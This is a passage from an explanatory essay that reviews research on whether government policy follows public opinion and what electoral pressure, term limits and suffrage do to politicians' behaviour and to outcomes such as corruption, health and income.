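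In Gilens's data, middle-income and affluent support differed by more than 10 points on only 18 per cent of the questions. Even on those, the two groups tended to like and dislike the same proposals, with a correlation of 0.68. Enns calculated each of these proposals' chance of passing if the government had followed the middle and ignored the affluent. For about two-thirds of them, this chance was within the margin of error of the prediction for a government that followed the affluent.

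Gilens replied that there was too little coincidence to suppose that middle-income Americans were satisfied with policy, and that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns pointed out in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison used only 5.1 per cent of the data. He estimated that if the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004 would have been different.

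Enns and Gilens are partly answering different questions. Enns asks what middle-income people got, and he seems to be right about that, although 20 outcomes could matter a lot if they included a major tax law. Gilens asks whether their opinions made any difference, and the small number of changed outcomes doesn't settle that. Preferences also don't coincide across every division in the electorate. Enns found a correlation of only 0.43 between the preferences of strong Democrats and strong Republicans, so people whose party is out of power cannot count on often getting what they want just because those in power happen to want it too.

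### Who wins when the groups disagree

Gilens and Page also wrote that average citizens "generally lose" when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests. Bashir (2015) checked this in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*. Majorities of middle-income and high-income people were on opposite sides in 185 of the 1,779 cases, and middle-income people got the outcome they wanted in 47 per cent of those 185. The result was about the same in the cases where the gap between the groups was large.

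J. Alexander Branham, then a doctoral student at the University of Texas, raised similar doubts in a conference talk described in Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. He later published the argument with Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien as *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). They also found that when affluent and middle-income people disagreed, the affluent won only slightly more often.

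A win rate near half doesn't necessarily mean equal influence, because most proposals fail whoever supports them, which favours the side that opposes change. Bashir notes that in these disputes the middle was more likely than the affluent to want things left as they were. Suppose the middle opposes change in 60 disputes out of 100 and favours it in 40, and one proposal in three passes regardless of who wants it. The middle then wins 40 of the 60 and about 13 of the 40, or 53 in all, without having any influence. If change was as rare in the real disputes as in the rest of the data, the middle's 47 per cent is a little lower than it would have been if neither group had any influence. The affluent do seem to have had an advantage, though a far smaller one than "generally lose" suggests.

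The bias against change also affects the affluent. When at least 80 per cent of middle-income people favoured a change, it took place 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when at least 80 per cent of the affluent favoured it. When neither group favoured a change, it still took place 23 per cent of the time. The three sets of preferences in Gilens and Page's full calculation account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

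A tally of wins can also count one decision several times, because pollsters ask about some issues repeatedly. Bashir found that Gilens's data include at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement and record nine separate victories for the affluent, although Congress approved the agreement only once.

### Whether the data can separate the groups

Across all the proposals, the correlation between middle-income and affluent support is 0.94. Gilens and Page thought part of this correlation came from quirks of the surveys, such as a question whose wording pushes every respondent towards "yes." Correcting for these quirks reduced it to 0.78, which is still high.

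Bashir tested whether Gilens and Page's method works when the two groups' preferences are so similar. He generated artificial data with the same correlations, set the influence of average citizens himself, and then tried to recover it by regression. When he set it at about 0.4, more than half the figure for the affluent, his estimate was essentially zero in over a fifth of the trials. The problem went away when he made the groups' preferences less alike. By his figures, a result like Gilens and Page's was only about 2.5 times as likely with an influence of 0.03 as with one of 0.41, which is weak support for the strong claim that average citizens have almost no influence.

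Gilens disputed the simulation in the same journal in 2016. He and Page continued to defend their conclusion, though they called some of the criticism sensible.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research*, raises doubts that do not rely on Bashir's simulation. He reports that Gilens and Page's result is sensitive to their correction for survey quirks, which he thinks is almost certainly too large. He mainly criticizes a second method, which Gilens used in a 2005 article and a 2012 book. Gilens kept only the proposals on which two income groups differed by more than 10 points, because the rest could not show which group the government was following. Among the 723 proposals where the poor and the affluent differed this much, the coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor.

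Many researchers adopted this method because it seemed sensible. An example with invented numbers shows how it can go wrong. Each row has the same number of proposals.

| Who likes the proposal more | Poor people in favour | Affluent people in favour | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

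Among the proposals that the affluent like more, the adoption rate rises from 35 to 45 per cent as support among the poor rises from 30 to 50 per cent. Among those that the poor like more, it rises from 25 to 35 per cent as their support rises from 50 to 70 per cent. But if a researcher combines the two groups, the adoption rate is 35 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor are in favour, and she will conclude that their opinion makes no difference. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

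Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data. He also tried Gilens's method on artificial data in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, but proposals that the affluent liked more had a better chance of passing. The method gave coefficients of 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor, almost the same as in the real data. It also produces some results that are hard to believe. Researchers who used it to compare men and women found that policy ignored women's preferences or even went against them, although women are more than half the population and vote more than men do.

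This does not prove that the government listened to the poor, because the figures in the table also fit a government that ignores them completely. The adoption rate rises from 25 to 35 to 45 per cent as support among the affluent rises from 30 to 50 to 70 per cent, and at any given level of affluent support it is the same whatever the poor think. Enns acknowledges the same difficulty in the real data. When he corrected for the paradox and applied the method to artificial data in which only the affluent had influence, the poor still had a coefficient of 0.31. The two groups' preferences are too similar to tell from these data which group the government listened to.

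### How much the criticism changes

Proposals were still more likely to pass when the affluent liked them more than the poor did. Enns estimates that a proposal favoured by half of the affluent had about a 38 per cent chance of adoption if fewer of the poor favoured it, and about 24 per cent if more of them did. A government that gave both groups equal weight would probably not adopt a proposal less often when more of the poor wanted it.

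Enns doubts that this counts as an advantage for the affluent, because the higher chance applies even to proposals that most of them dislike. In 1986, for example, only 17 per cent of the affluent favoured a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, but the pattern made the cut more likely to pass because even fewer of the poor, 6 per cent, favoured it. Enns also thinks it implausible that politicians compare the two groups' poll figures before deciding. The political scientist Robert Erikson has suggested another explanation, that lobbies, very rich donors and politicians themselves may happen to favour the kinds of policy that the affluent like more than the poor do.

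In an exchange with Enns, Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?*, accepted the statistical point but asked whether the political conclusion had changed much. He thought most people had always understood the claim that politicians listen to the rich to mean that they listen to the rich more than to other people. Enns answered that many journalists took the claim literally, and that people who believe politicians ignore them completely have little reason to take part in politics.

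The criticism shows that these data don't support the literal claim that average citizens have no influence. But it doesn't establish that they have as much influence as the affluent, and Enns doesn't say that it does.

None of this evidence is about the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Page and Gilens suspect that multimillionaires and billionaires have much of the influence they detected, but ordinary surveys include too few such people to test this.

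Other studies of representation by income have also had mixed results. Larry Bartels found that US senators responded more to their richer constituents, but he could not show the same for members of the House of Representatives. Yosef Bhatti and Robert Erikson repeated the Senate analysis with much larger samples and did not find the difference. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington used ballot results instead of polls, comparing California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. They found that legislators represented poor neighbourhoods no worse than rich ones.

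### Policy and the public as a whole

Researchers can avoid the problem of similar preferences by asking whether policy follows the public in general. Enns tested this on Gilens's 1,779 proposals, putting every measure on the same scale. The coefficient was 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business lobbies and 1.11 for groups with mass memberships. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant. Enns cautions that nobody can know whether this is the right model, but its results give no evidence that lobbies outweigh the public.

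In 1983, long before Page worked with Gilens, he and Robert Shapiro published a study of 357 substantial shifts in Americans' opinions on policy between 1935 and 1979. A year after the shift, policy had moved in the same direction in 43 per cent of cases and in the opposite direction in 22 per cent. In most of the rest it had not changed. So when policy did change, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy matched large shifts in opinion more often than small ones.

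Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. If the government spends less on health than people want, many will tell pollsters it should spend more. If it then raises spending, fewer will say so, even if nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien found this pattern in the United States, Britain and Canada. Governments also tended to adjust spending in the direction people had asked for, though they did so better in some countries and policy areas than in others.

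People asked about spending compare what they want with what the government already does, so a poll can be misleading. Support for more health spending might drop from 60 to 45 per cent after the government raises it. A researcher who compares the new poll with the new budget will see high spending and low support for more, and may think the government is out of touch when it has just done what people wanted. This thermostat effect requires the public to notice roughly what the government is doing. Even voters who blame a governor for the price of oil can evidently tell whether spending on a few prominent issues has gone up or down.

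In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with law on 39 policies in the American states, including abortion, health care and education. They estimated opinion in each state statistically from national surveys. States where a policy had more support were much more likely to have it, but state law matched the majority's view only about half the time.

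To see how both can be true, imagine 20 states where support for some law ranges evenly from 51 to 70 per cent, and each state passes the law only if support is above 60 per cent. Support then predicts perfectly which states have the law, although half of them lack it despite majority support. This higher threshold might come from lobbies, a powerful committee or the time it takes to pass any law.

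Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw's 2018 article and their book *Dynamic Democracy* (2022) cover the longest period, estimating how liberal each state's public and policies were from the 1930s to the 2010s. When a state's public became more liberal, its policies later moved the same way, more clearly on social issues than on economic ones. The change in any one year was small, but it added up over decades. Only a fraction of it came from one party replacing the other in office. Much of the rest seems to have come from incumbents adapting to their voters, as they would if they wanted to keep their jobs.

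These results are more compatible than they first appear. States can move left overall across 30 years and still have many laws that most people dislike, and Lax and Phillips counted such laws. But if a voter needs a law changed this year, it does little for her that the state will probably move toward her view over decades.

### Unequal responsiveness in Europe

American campaigns rely heavily on private donations, which might explain why policy there seems closer to the wishes of the affluent. Researchers have therefore repeated Gilens's analysis in countries where parties depend less on private money and incomes are more equal. In Germany, Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer compared survey responses from 1980 to 2013 with what the government later did. Policy corresponded to the preferences of better-off Germans but had no connection, or even a negative one, with those of the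 poor. Wouter Schakel reported a similar imbalance in the Netherlands.

If these findings are right, campaign money cannot be the whole cause. Members of parliament in both countries are far more likely than their voters to have university degrees, and poorer people vote less often. Either difference might contribute.

But Schakel and others followed Gilens in keeping only the proposals on which the groups differ, so Simpson's paradox could affect their results too. Some European researchers instead include the size of the gap between two groups as a variable. Enns shows that this either forces the two groups' estimated influence to be equal and opposite or just rearranges the original calculation. Using other methods, Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen concluded that policy in rich democracies serves the middle class better than Gilens's results would suggest. The European studies show that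 the pattern is not unique to the United States, but for now they are no better than the American studies at identifying whose opinion caused it.

### What a match between opinion and policy leaves unexplained

Even a perfect match between policy and public opinion would not show that the public controlled policy, because voters often take their opinions from their party and may even revise their memories to fit. *Is Democracy Bunk?*, Musgrave's review of Achen and Bartels's book, notes that 63 per cent of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but only 38 per cent later recalled having done so. Democrats, whose party had turned against the war, were the most likely to have forgotten.

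Suppose a president announces that she wants a tariff. Support rises from 40 to 60 per cent because her followers trust her, and six months later Congress passes the tariff. A researcher would see opinion change before policy and might conclude that the government had responded to the public. The order of events is therefore less informative than it seems, unless the researcher also knows what politicians were saying before opinion changed.

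Opinion and policy may also move together because something else affects both. Gelman found in earlier work that political differences between Republican and Democratic states were much more closely related to the views of higher-income voters than to those of poorer voters. A researcher comparing states would therefore find that politicians' positions track the views of the well-off, but the cause could be where Republican and Democratic voters live rather than politicians listening to richer people.

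Surveys also leave out most of what governments do. Pollsters ask about proposals that are already in the news, and Achen and Bartels observe that ordinary citizens take no part in most government decisions. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that an idea reaches the public agenda only if some of the richest 1 per cent support it. If so, the rich could control policy mainly by keeping proposals off the agenda, even if the public had real influence over the rest. Surveys cannot test this because they do not cover the missing proposals. Survey answers also lack detail. Someone who tells a pollster that she favours a tax cut has not said which taxes, or what the government should stop paying for.

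Finally, policy might follow opinion for reasons other than elections. Enns notes that even authoritarian governments consider public opinion, since unpopular rulers risk riots and coups. To measure how much elections add, researchers need cases in which politicians' need to win votes changed while the public and its opinions stayed much the same.

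## What changes when politicians face re-election or new voters gain the vote

Term limits and extensions of the vote let researchers study how electoral pressure affects politicians. Two governors may run similar states in similar years, but if term limits bar one of them from running again, only the other can lose votes by governing badly. When new groups gain the vote, politicians need the support of people they could previously ignore. Researchers measure what politicians do when this pressure rises or falls, not how well voters reason, so their results already include any weakening of the pressure by voters' mistakes.

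### Governors who cannot run again

*Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared US governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those barred by term limits. In Ferejohn's model, only governors who can run again have a reason to work. Besley and Case found that taxes and spending were higher in governors' final terms, but only under Democrats. Their 1993 working paper of the same title also reports effects on state minimum wages and workers' compensation. Democrats seemed to lose votes after one of their governors had served a final term.

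When Besley and Case extended the data to the mid-1990s for a 2003 article, they found that the effect had gradually disappeared, and they suspected that they had left something out. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, think the missing factor was the length of the limit. In the 1950s most term-limited governors could serve only one term. Between 1965 and 1992, 14 states began to allow two terms. A governor in her second and last term does not face re-election, but she has already won it once. By then voters have had a chance to remove the worst governors, and those who remain have experience.

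The change allowed Alt and colleagues to make two comparisons, both with governors serving the only term the law allowed them. Any difference between their records and those of first-term governors who could run again should come from sanctioning, while any difference from second-term governors who could not run again should come from what Alt and colleagues call competence. The table shows both comparisons.

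| | First term, could run again (sanctioning) | Second and final term (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per head | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per head | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (not significant) |

On these figures, the earlier effect may have faded because the governors who reached a final term were better, even though voters had lost control over them. When most term-limited governors were in their only term, they spent about 5 per cent more than governors who could run again. Once states allowed two terms, term-limited governors had already won re-election, and by the same estimates they spent less than 1 per cent more than first-term governors.

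Competence in this sense combines selection with experience, and Alt and colleagues could not separate the two, because no governor gains second-term experience without winning re-election. They compared first-term governors who went on to win with those who lost or withdrew. Growth had been about 0.7 points higher under the winners, and taxes 2.5 per cent lower. But some of the winners may only have been lucky, like the governors of oil states who were re-elected when the price of oil rose. Good results in the second term are better evidence of selection, because luck in the first term does not make luck in the second more likely.

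Some states changed their term limits while a popular governor was in office and let that governor benefit, which could make governors who were allowed to run again look better than they otherwise would. When Alt and colleagues left out whoever was in office at the time of the change, the tax estimates hardly moved and the other estimates grew. They also compared second-term governors in states with no term limit, who could run again, with those in states with a two-term limit, who could not. Under the governors who could run again, taxes were about 3 per cent lower and interest rates on state debt were 0.12 percentage points lower, but there was no clear difference in spending or growth.

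Alt and colleagues treat low taxes and spending as signs of effort, on the grounds that American voters punish governors who let taxes and spending grow quickly. A voter who wanted better schools might not see low spending that way. It is also uncertain whether the prospect of re-election leads governors to raise or lower taxes. Per Fredriksson, Le Wang and Patrick Warren reported in 2013 that Democratic governors raised taxes when they could run again and cut them when they could not, the reverse of Besley and Case's finding. These studies are better evidence that the prospect of re-election changes what governors do than that it makes them keep taxes and spending low.

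Studies of other subjects also find that re-election incentives change what officials do. List and Sturm found strong effects on governors' environmental policy between 1960 and 2000. Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber found in 2007 that judges who face opponents in partisan elections give harsher sentences than judges who face only a retention vote, mostly because of their different incentives. This is sanctioning too, but harsher sentences are not necessarily better government.

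Later work also supports the finding that voters keep better politicians when the law lets them. Fowler (2024), who criticised the shark and football studies, reviews research on term limits and concludes that they would remove high-quality officials. But Smart and Sturm show in theory that term limits can sometimes improve selection, because politicians with less to gain from another term reveal more of their true preferences.

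### Theft by Brazilian mayors

Theft by politicians plainly harms voters, whereas lower taxes may or may not help them. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) tested whether Brazilian mayors steal less when they want voters' support. They measured theft using the same federal audits of towns as in their earlier study of how voters reacted to corruption. Since a 1997 constitutional amendment, mayors may serve two terms in a row and must then step down. Ferraz and Finan compared first-term and second-term mayors from 2001 to 2004, considering only towns in the same state that auditors had examined at the same time.

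First-term mayors misappropriated 27 per cent less of the federal money their towns received than second-term mayors did. A typical town received about $2 million, and a second-term mayor stole about $55,000 more of it than a first-term mayor, which implies that second-term mayors stole about 10 per cent and first-term mayors about 7.5 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments*, Ferraz and Finan (2007) reported that second-term mayors took 57 per cent more, whereas the published figure works out at 37 per cent more.

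Every second-term mayor has won re-election, so second-term mayors may be more skilled politicians than first-term mayors. If skilled politicians are also better at stealing, that difference alone could explain the gap in corruption. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win the next election, and the gap stayed the same. It also remained when they compared towns where the incumbent had barely won in 2000 with towns where he had barely lost. These towns should be alike on average, except that one group has a mayor who cannot run again.

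Second-term mayors might also steal more because they have learned how. Ferraz and Finan cannot rule this out entirely, but second-term mayors still stole more than first-term mayors with equally long political careers. There was no such gap in kinds of mismanagement that voters would be unlikely to notice without an audit, though experience would probably have affected those too. First-term mayors were also better at attracting federal money for public works, and their advantage grew as the election approached.

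The prospect of re-election made the most difference in towns with little else to restrain a mayor. Where there were no local media, first-term mayors stole a share of the money 9 percentage points smaller than second-term mayors did. Where there were local media or a public prosecutor, the two groups behaved much the same. Voters need information to punish a mayor who steals, but Ferraz and Finan point out that they can also notice a missing clinic or an unfinished road. In towns with a newspaper or a prosecutor, fear of exposure or jail may already have restrained second-term mayors, who could not seek re-election.

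*The Incumbency Curse*, a later study by Klasnja and Titiunik, suggests one reason that final-term mayors in Brazil behaved so badly. In the country's mayoral elections from 1996 to 2012, a party that had just won the mayor's office lost many votes at later elections. Klasnja and Titiunik attribute this to term limits combined with politicians' weak ties to their parties. A mayor who cannot run again and hardly cares about her party has little reason to protect its reputation. Where parties are stronger, colleagues who still need to win elections might restrain her, and the gap between first and final terms could be smaller.

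### Women's suffrage and child deaths

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, when a constitutional amendment extended it nationwide. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) used these dates to study how politicians responded. He looked for sudden changes in legislators' votes, public spending and child deaths after each state's law.

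Legislators immediately began to vote differently, and local spending on public health rose sharply. Much of the money paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene. Scientists had recently shown that bacteria cause disease, but this was little help to a mother who had never heard that she should boil milk. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Deaths fell only from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, so general prosperity is an unlikely cause.

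Women's organisations had led the hygiene campaigns before women could vote, so a strong reform movement may have won both the vote and the health budget in the same state at about the same time. The sudden shifts after each law make that less likely but don't rule it out. Other researchers have found that public spending, especially on maternity and education, rose after women gained the vote. Morgan-Collins (2018) cites several of them but notes that some early gains were later reversed. Congress, for example, began funding care for mothers and infants in 1921 and let the programme lapse in 1929.

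### Brazil's voting machines

People who cannot fill in a ballot gain little from the right to vote. Brazilian voters used to have to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and many of those with little schooling made mistakes that spoiled their votes. In the 1990s Brazil introduced voting machines that guided voters through the process and showed them a picture of the candidate they had chosen. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, studied what happened when these people's votes began to count.

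In the 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used the machines. A town of 41,000 voters is much like a town of 40,000, so a sudden difference in spoiled votes at the cut-off must come from the machines. An earlier version of Fujiwara's study estimated that 11 per cent of the electorate in effect gained the vote.

State governments provide much of Brazil's health care, and a state contains towns of every size, so comparing towns on either side of the cut-off could not show how the machines affected policy. Fujiwara instead used the timing of their introduction. No town had the machines in 1994, larger towns had them in 1998, and every town had them by 2002. If the newly counted votes affected policy, states where many people lived in larger towns should have changed their spending first, and the other states should have caught up over the next four years.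 Health care spending followed this pattern. A steady trend in the more urban states would not explain it, because such a trend would have kept them ahead. Oxfam's *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives and increased health spending* (2017) puts the rise in health spending at about a third.

Mothers with little education then saw a doctor more often during pregnancy and had fewer underweight babies. The same did not happen for mothers with more education, as one would expect if politicians were responding to the newly counted votes. States also elected more legislators with little schooling, so part of the effect may have come from different people holding office.

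However, the machines also affected fraud. *Free or fair elections?*, a later study of the same reform, found that they made it harder to add false votes during the count but relatively more attractive to get people to vote more than once. Politicians who could no longer rely on a dishonest count may have had to work harder for real votes. Fujiwara's results would then partly reflect more honest counting, making it harder to say how much came from the votes of the less educated.

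Fujiwara and Miller count higher public spending as a benefit, while Alt and colleagues count lower spending as one. The results are consistent if politicians give more weight to the wishes of the voters they need, since poor Brazilian mothers and American taxpayers wanted different things.

### Whether elections move politicians or only replace them

Suffrage laws and voting machines changed policy partly by changing what existing politicians wanted to do, and perhaps partly by changing who won. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect Or Elect Policies?*, tried to separate these two effects. Voters *affect* policies if competition for votes pushes both candidates towards the centre, and only *elect* them if the election decides which candidate takes office but not how she votes once there.

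They tested this in the US House of Representatives, where a party that has just won a seat usually has a better chance of winning it next time. If the last election was very close, it is almost a matter of chance which party has this advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Democrats score 80 on a scale of how liberal their votes are, and Republicans from similar districts score 30. A party that barely won last time has a 75 per cent chance of winning again, and one that barely lost has a 25 per cent chance. The average score after the next election will be 67.5 where a Democrat barely won last time and 42.5 where a Republican did. This 25-point gap comes entirely from the difference in each party's chance of winning. If the Democrats' greater strength also pulled both parties' nominees to the left, the gap would be wider.

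Lee and colleagues found that the change in winners could explain the entire observed gap. A large increase in the Democrats' strength in a district did not move either party's nominee to the left. Lee and colleagues suggest that politicians cannot make credible promises to compromise, because voters know that a winner is free to return to her own views. *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”* (Button, 2018) repeated the analysis with newer statistical methods and results up to 2012, and reached the same conclusion.

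This appears to conflict with the finding that most of the states' responsiveness to opinion came from incumbents adapting. But Lee and colleagues varied one party's strength in one district, while Caughey and Warshaw's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* followed changes in whole states' opinions over decades. A shift in opinion might change what both parties consider acceptable, which a temporary advantage in one seat does not. Lee and colleagues also did not study members of Congress who no longer needed votes. Other researchers have compared retiring members with the rest. Several found that retiring members vote less often, but researchers disagree about whether the votes those members do cast change.

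Elections may therefore affect politicians' effort and honesty more than their ideology. A representative who believes in lower taxes can lose a few moderate voters but gain the approval of her donors and party, while a mayor who steals the school budget gains no such support.

### How much it matters which party wins

If voters mainly choose between two sets of policies, their choice matters only as much as those sets differ. Caughey, Warshaw and Xu measured this difference in the American states in *Incremental Democracy* (2017). They combined nearly 150 policies, from welfare payments to abortion law, into a yearly score of how liberal each state's policies were between 1936 and 2014. They then compared states where a Democrat had barely won the governorship with states where a Republican had. They also followed states over time, allowing for national trends and each state's recent policies.

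Until the 1980s, the winner's party made almost no difference to state policy. For example, Ohio's Democrats won the governorship and both houses of the legislature in 1948 and passed no major liberal law in two years. The effect has since grown to about twice the average for the whole period, and it is largest in states where the two parties' politicians are furthest apart, but it remains small. Of 45 policies that a state either has or lacks, having a Democrat rather than a Republican as governor in 2010 changed about a quarter of one, or half a per cent. It also raised the average family's welfare payment by little more than $1 a month. Control of either house of the legislature had a similar effect. Four years after a party narrowly won the lower house, its effect on policy had disappeared, perhaps because voters had turned to the other party.

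When Caughey and colleagues put politicians' voting records and policies on a comparable scale, the difference between the parties was nearly a hundred times larger in voting records than in policies. They suggest that compromise and the difficulty of changing any law keep most of the difference in voting from reaching policy. They find this somewhat reassuring, because policy does not swing wildly between two extremes that most people dislike. But it also means that voters who want change get little of it by winning an election. At the current rate, Republicans would need to govern Massachusetts for many decades to make its policies as conservative as Mississippi's.

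An average over many policies can hide a few large changes. After Republicans took full control of North Carolina in 2012, they cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax and tightened restrictions on abortion. Grumbach (2018), in *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, looked at 16 issue areas separately between 1970 and 2014 and found that policy increasingly depended on which party governed. A person's tax burden and access to abortion came to depend more on the state she lived in. Both studies end in 2014, before the Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion in 2022 and many Republican-controlled states did so. The estimate of half a per cent of policies is therefore probably too low for the present, and it doesn't measure how much the changed policies matter to the people they affect.

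### How elections can work when voters judge badly

About 40 per cent of Brazilian mayors have won re-election since the law first allowed it, so even an honest first-term mayor cannot count on a second term. First-term mayors still stole less than second-term mayors. This fits the earlier worked example, as long as luck does not decide too many elections.

Politicians also act on how they expect voters to react, and they may expect a stronger reaction than voters would have. American legislators changed their votes as soon as women gained the suffrage, before women had voted on their records. The leaflets in the Metaketa trials changed few votes, but a mayor deciding whether to steal does not know whether a rival will find out or the radio will report it. If the punishment never comes, politicians may stop fearing it, which could be why some of the gains from women's suffrage did not last.

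Studies found these effects in a few countries where votes are mostly counted honestly and people have some freedom to criticise officials. Even there, the effects depend on the office and the kind of conduct. They also do not show how officials would behave with no elections at all. A mayor in her final term still has to hand the accounts to a successor, who may be an enemy, and about one in ten such mayors runs for higher office. A ruler who never had to leave office would face neither restraint, so the term-limit studies may understate the effect of elections.

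But she would also have less reason to steal quickly. Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Quoc-Anh Do argued in 2009 that politicians who are unsure of staying in office steal more while they can. A permanent ruler might leave more money in the treasury this year because she expects to control it next year too. Term limits cannot show which of these effects is stronger, because every official they apply to has to leave.

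## Outcomes under elected and unelected governments

The term-limit studies covered only officials in countries that held elections. To learn what governments do without elections, researchers have to compare whole countries. People live longer in countries with elected governments, but those countries are also mostly richer and better schooled, which could by itself explain the difference.

Researchers deal with this by following a country before and after it became a democracy, comparing it with autocracies that resembled it beforehand, or studying very close elections.

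It has also become harder to say which governments count as elected. Bas and Stone point out that most authoritarian regimes held no elections before the end of the Cold War, but most hold them now. Researchers therefore tend to score countries on several features together, such as honest elections, free speech, freedom to organise and limits on the head of government. Countries that score well usually have all of these features, so it is hard to tell which ones caused a difference in outcomes.

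### Famines

Famines killed more than 70 million people in the twentieth century, according to an estimate in The Journalist's Resource. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve because they cannot get food, even when there is enough of it, so a government that wants to prevent a famine usually can. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) he wrote that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy, rich or poor. According to *Democracies and Famines* (2016), he reasoned that a free press reports the danger, opposition politicians attack the government, and voters can remove it if it does nothing.

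The World Peace Foundation tested Amartya Sen's claim that famines do not occur in functioning democracies. It looked at 54 African countries since independence, about 2,500 country-years, and found no famine in a liberal democracy. The result fits the claim, but Africa has had few liberal democracies, so it could be due to chance. If, for example, they made up 100 of the 2,500 country-years, and famine occurred in 2 per cent of country-years under every kind of government, there would be a 13 per cent chance of finding no famine in those 100.

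Critics have also pointed to famines under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders of Sen can reply that these were not true famines, or that Malawi and Niger were not functioning democracies. But if a famine proves that a democracy was not functioning, no famine could count against Sen's claim. Autocracies can prevent famine too. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) gives the example of Kenya, which had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy.

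Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, explain why an elected government might let people starve. If a famine affects a small minority and relief would cost everyone else money, a government that wants as much support as possible may do nothing. They still expect fewer famine deaths in democracies, because their governments need the support of more people.

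Elections may not be the most important of Sen's three safeguards. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials greatly overstated harvests, and the state went on taking grain from starving villages. A free press might have exposed the false reports even without elections. The famine evidence therefore supports combining elections with open government, but it cannot show how much elections would achieve without that openness.

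### Adult deaths

Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, studied deaths in 170 countries. They began with 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 and stayed democratic until at least 2015. They compared each one with an artificial country, a weighted average of 55 countries that had been autocracies throughout. The weights were chosen to match the real country's income, schooling, child deaths and share of people living in cities.

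Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15 was 3 per cent higher in the new democracies than in their twins. For a 15-year-old who could expect to live another 55 years, that is about 20 extra months. Bollyky and colleagues left out deaths from HIV, because foreign donors paid for much of the treatment in democracies and autocracies alike.

The only new democracies in the comparison are those that lasted, which may make democracy look better than it is. A new democracy that collapsed during a crisis in which people were also dying younger was left out.

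Elected governments seem to do best on health problems that foreign aid does little to address. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda all added at least ten years to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016, while receiving a great deal of aid and holding elections that the opposition could not win. But donors spend little on heart disease or road accidents, and governments have to build clinics and enforce traffic laws themselves. Bollyky and colleagues gave each country a score that grew by up to one point a year, with the full point for a year of full democracy. Each extra point was associated with about 2 per cent fewer deaths from heart and circulatory disease over 20 years.

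They also tried to find out which part of democracy mattered. Their yearly score multiplies five ratings, for the right to vote, free and fair elections, elected officials, freedom of association and freedom of expression. They removed one rating at a time and repeated the calculation. When they removed the rating for free and fair elections, the link between democracy and deaths from heart disease, road accidents, tuberculosis and non-communicable diseases as a whole was no longer statistically significant. Removing any of the other four did not have this effect.

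This is the best evidence in the health research that elections themselves save lives, but it is weaker than it sounds. Bollyky and colleagues used a significance threshold of 1 per cent instead of the usual 5. When they left out elections, the link with heart disease only narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold, so it weakened but did not disappear. The link with non-communicable diseases as a whole more or less vanished, since chance alone would produce one as strong as what remained about half the time. The test also suggests that the other four features do little good without honest elections, but it doesn't show that honest elections would do as much good without the other four.

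### Income

Many economists once doubted that democracy made countries richer. John Gerring and colleagues, reviewing the research in 2005, concluded that its net effect on growth over the previous five decades was "negative or null." Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues disagreed in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019). Using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, they estimated that a country that becomes a democracy has about 20 per cent higher income per head after 25 years than it would otherwise have had, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

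They think earlier researchers went wrong because dictators often fall during a slump. Suppose income per head drops from 100 to 90, a democracy replaces the dictatorship, and income then climbs back to 100 as the slump ends. Democracy had no effect on income, but a researcher who measures growth after the change will credit it with a gain of 11 per cent, and one who compares average income before and after may blame it for a loss, because the new government started at 90.

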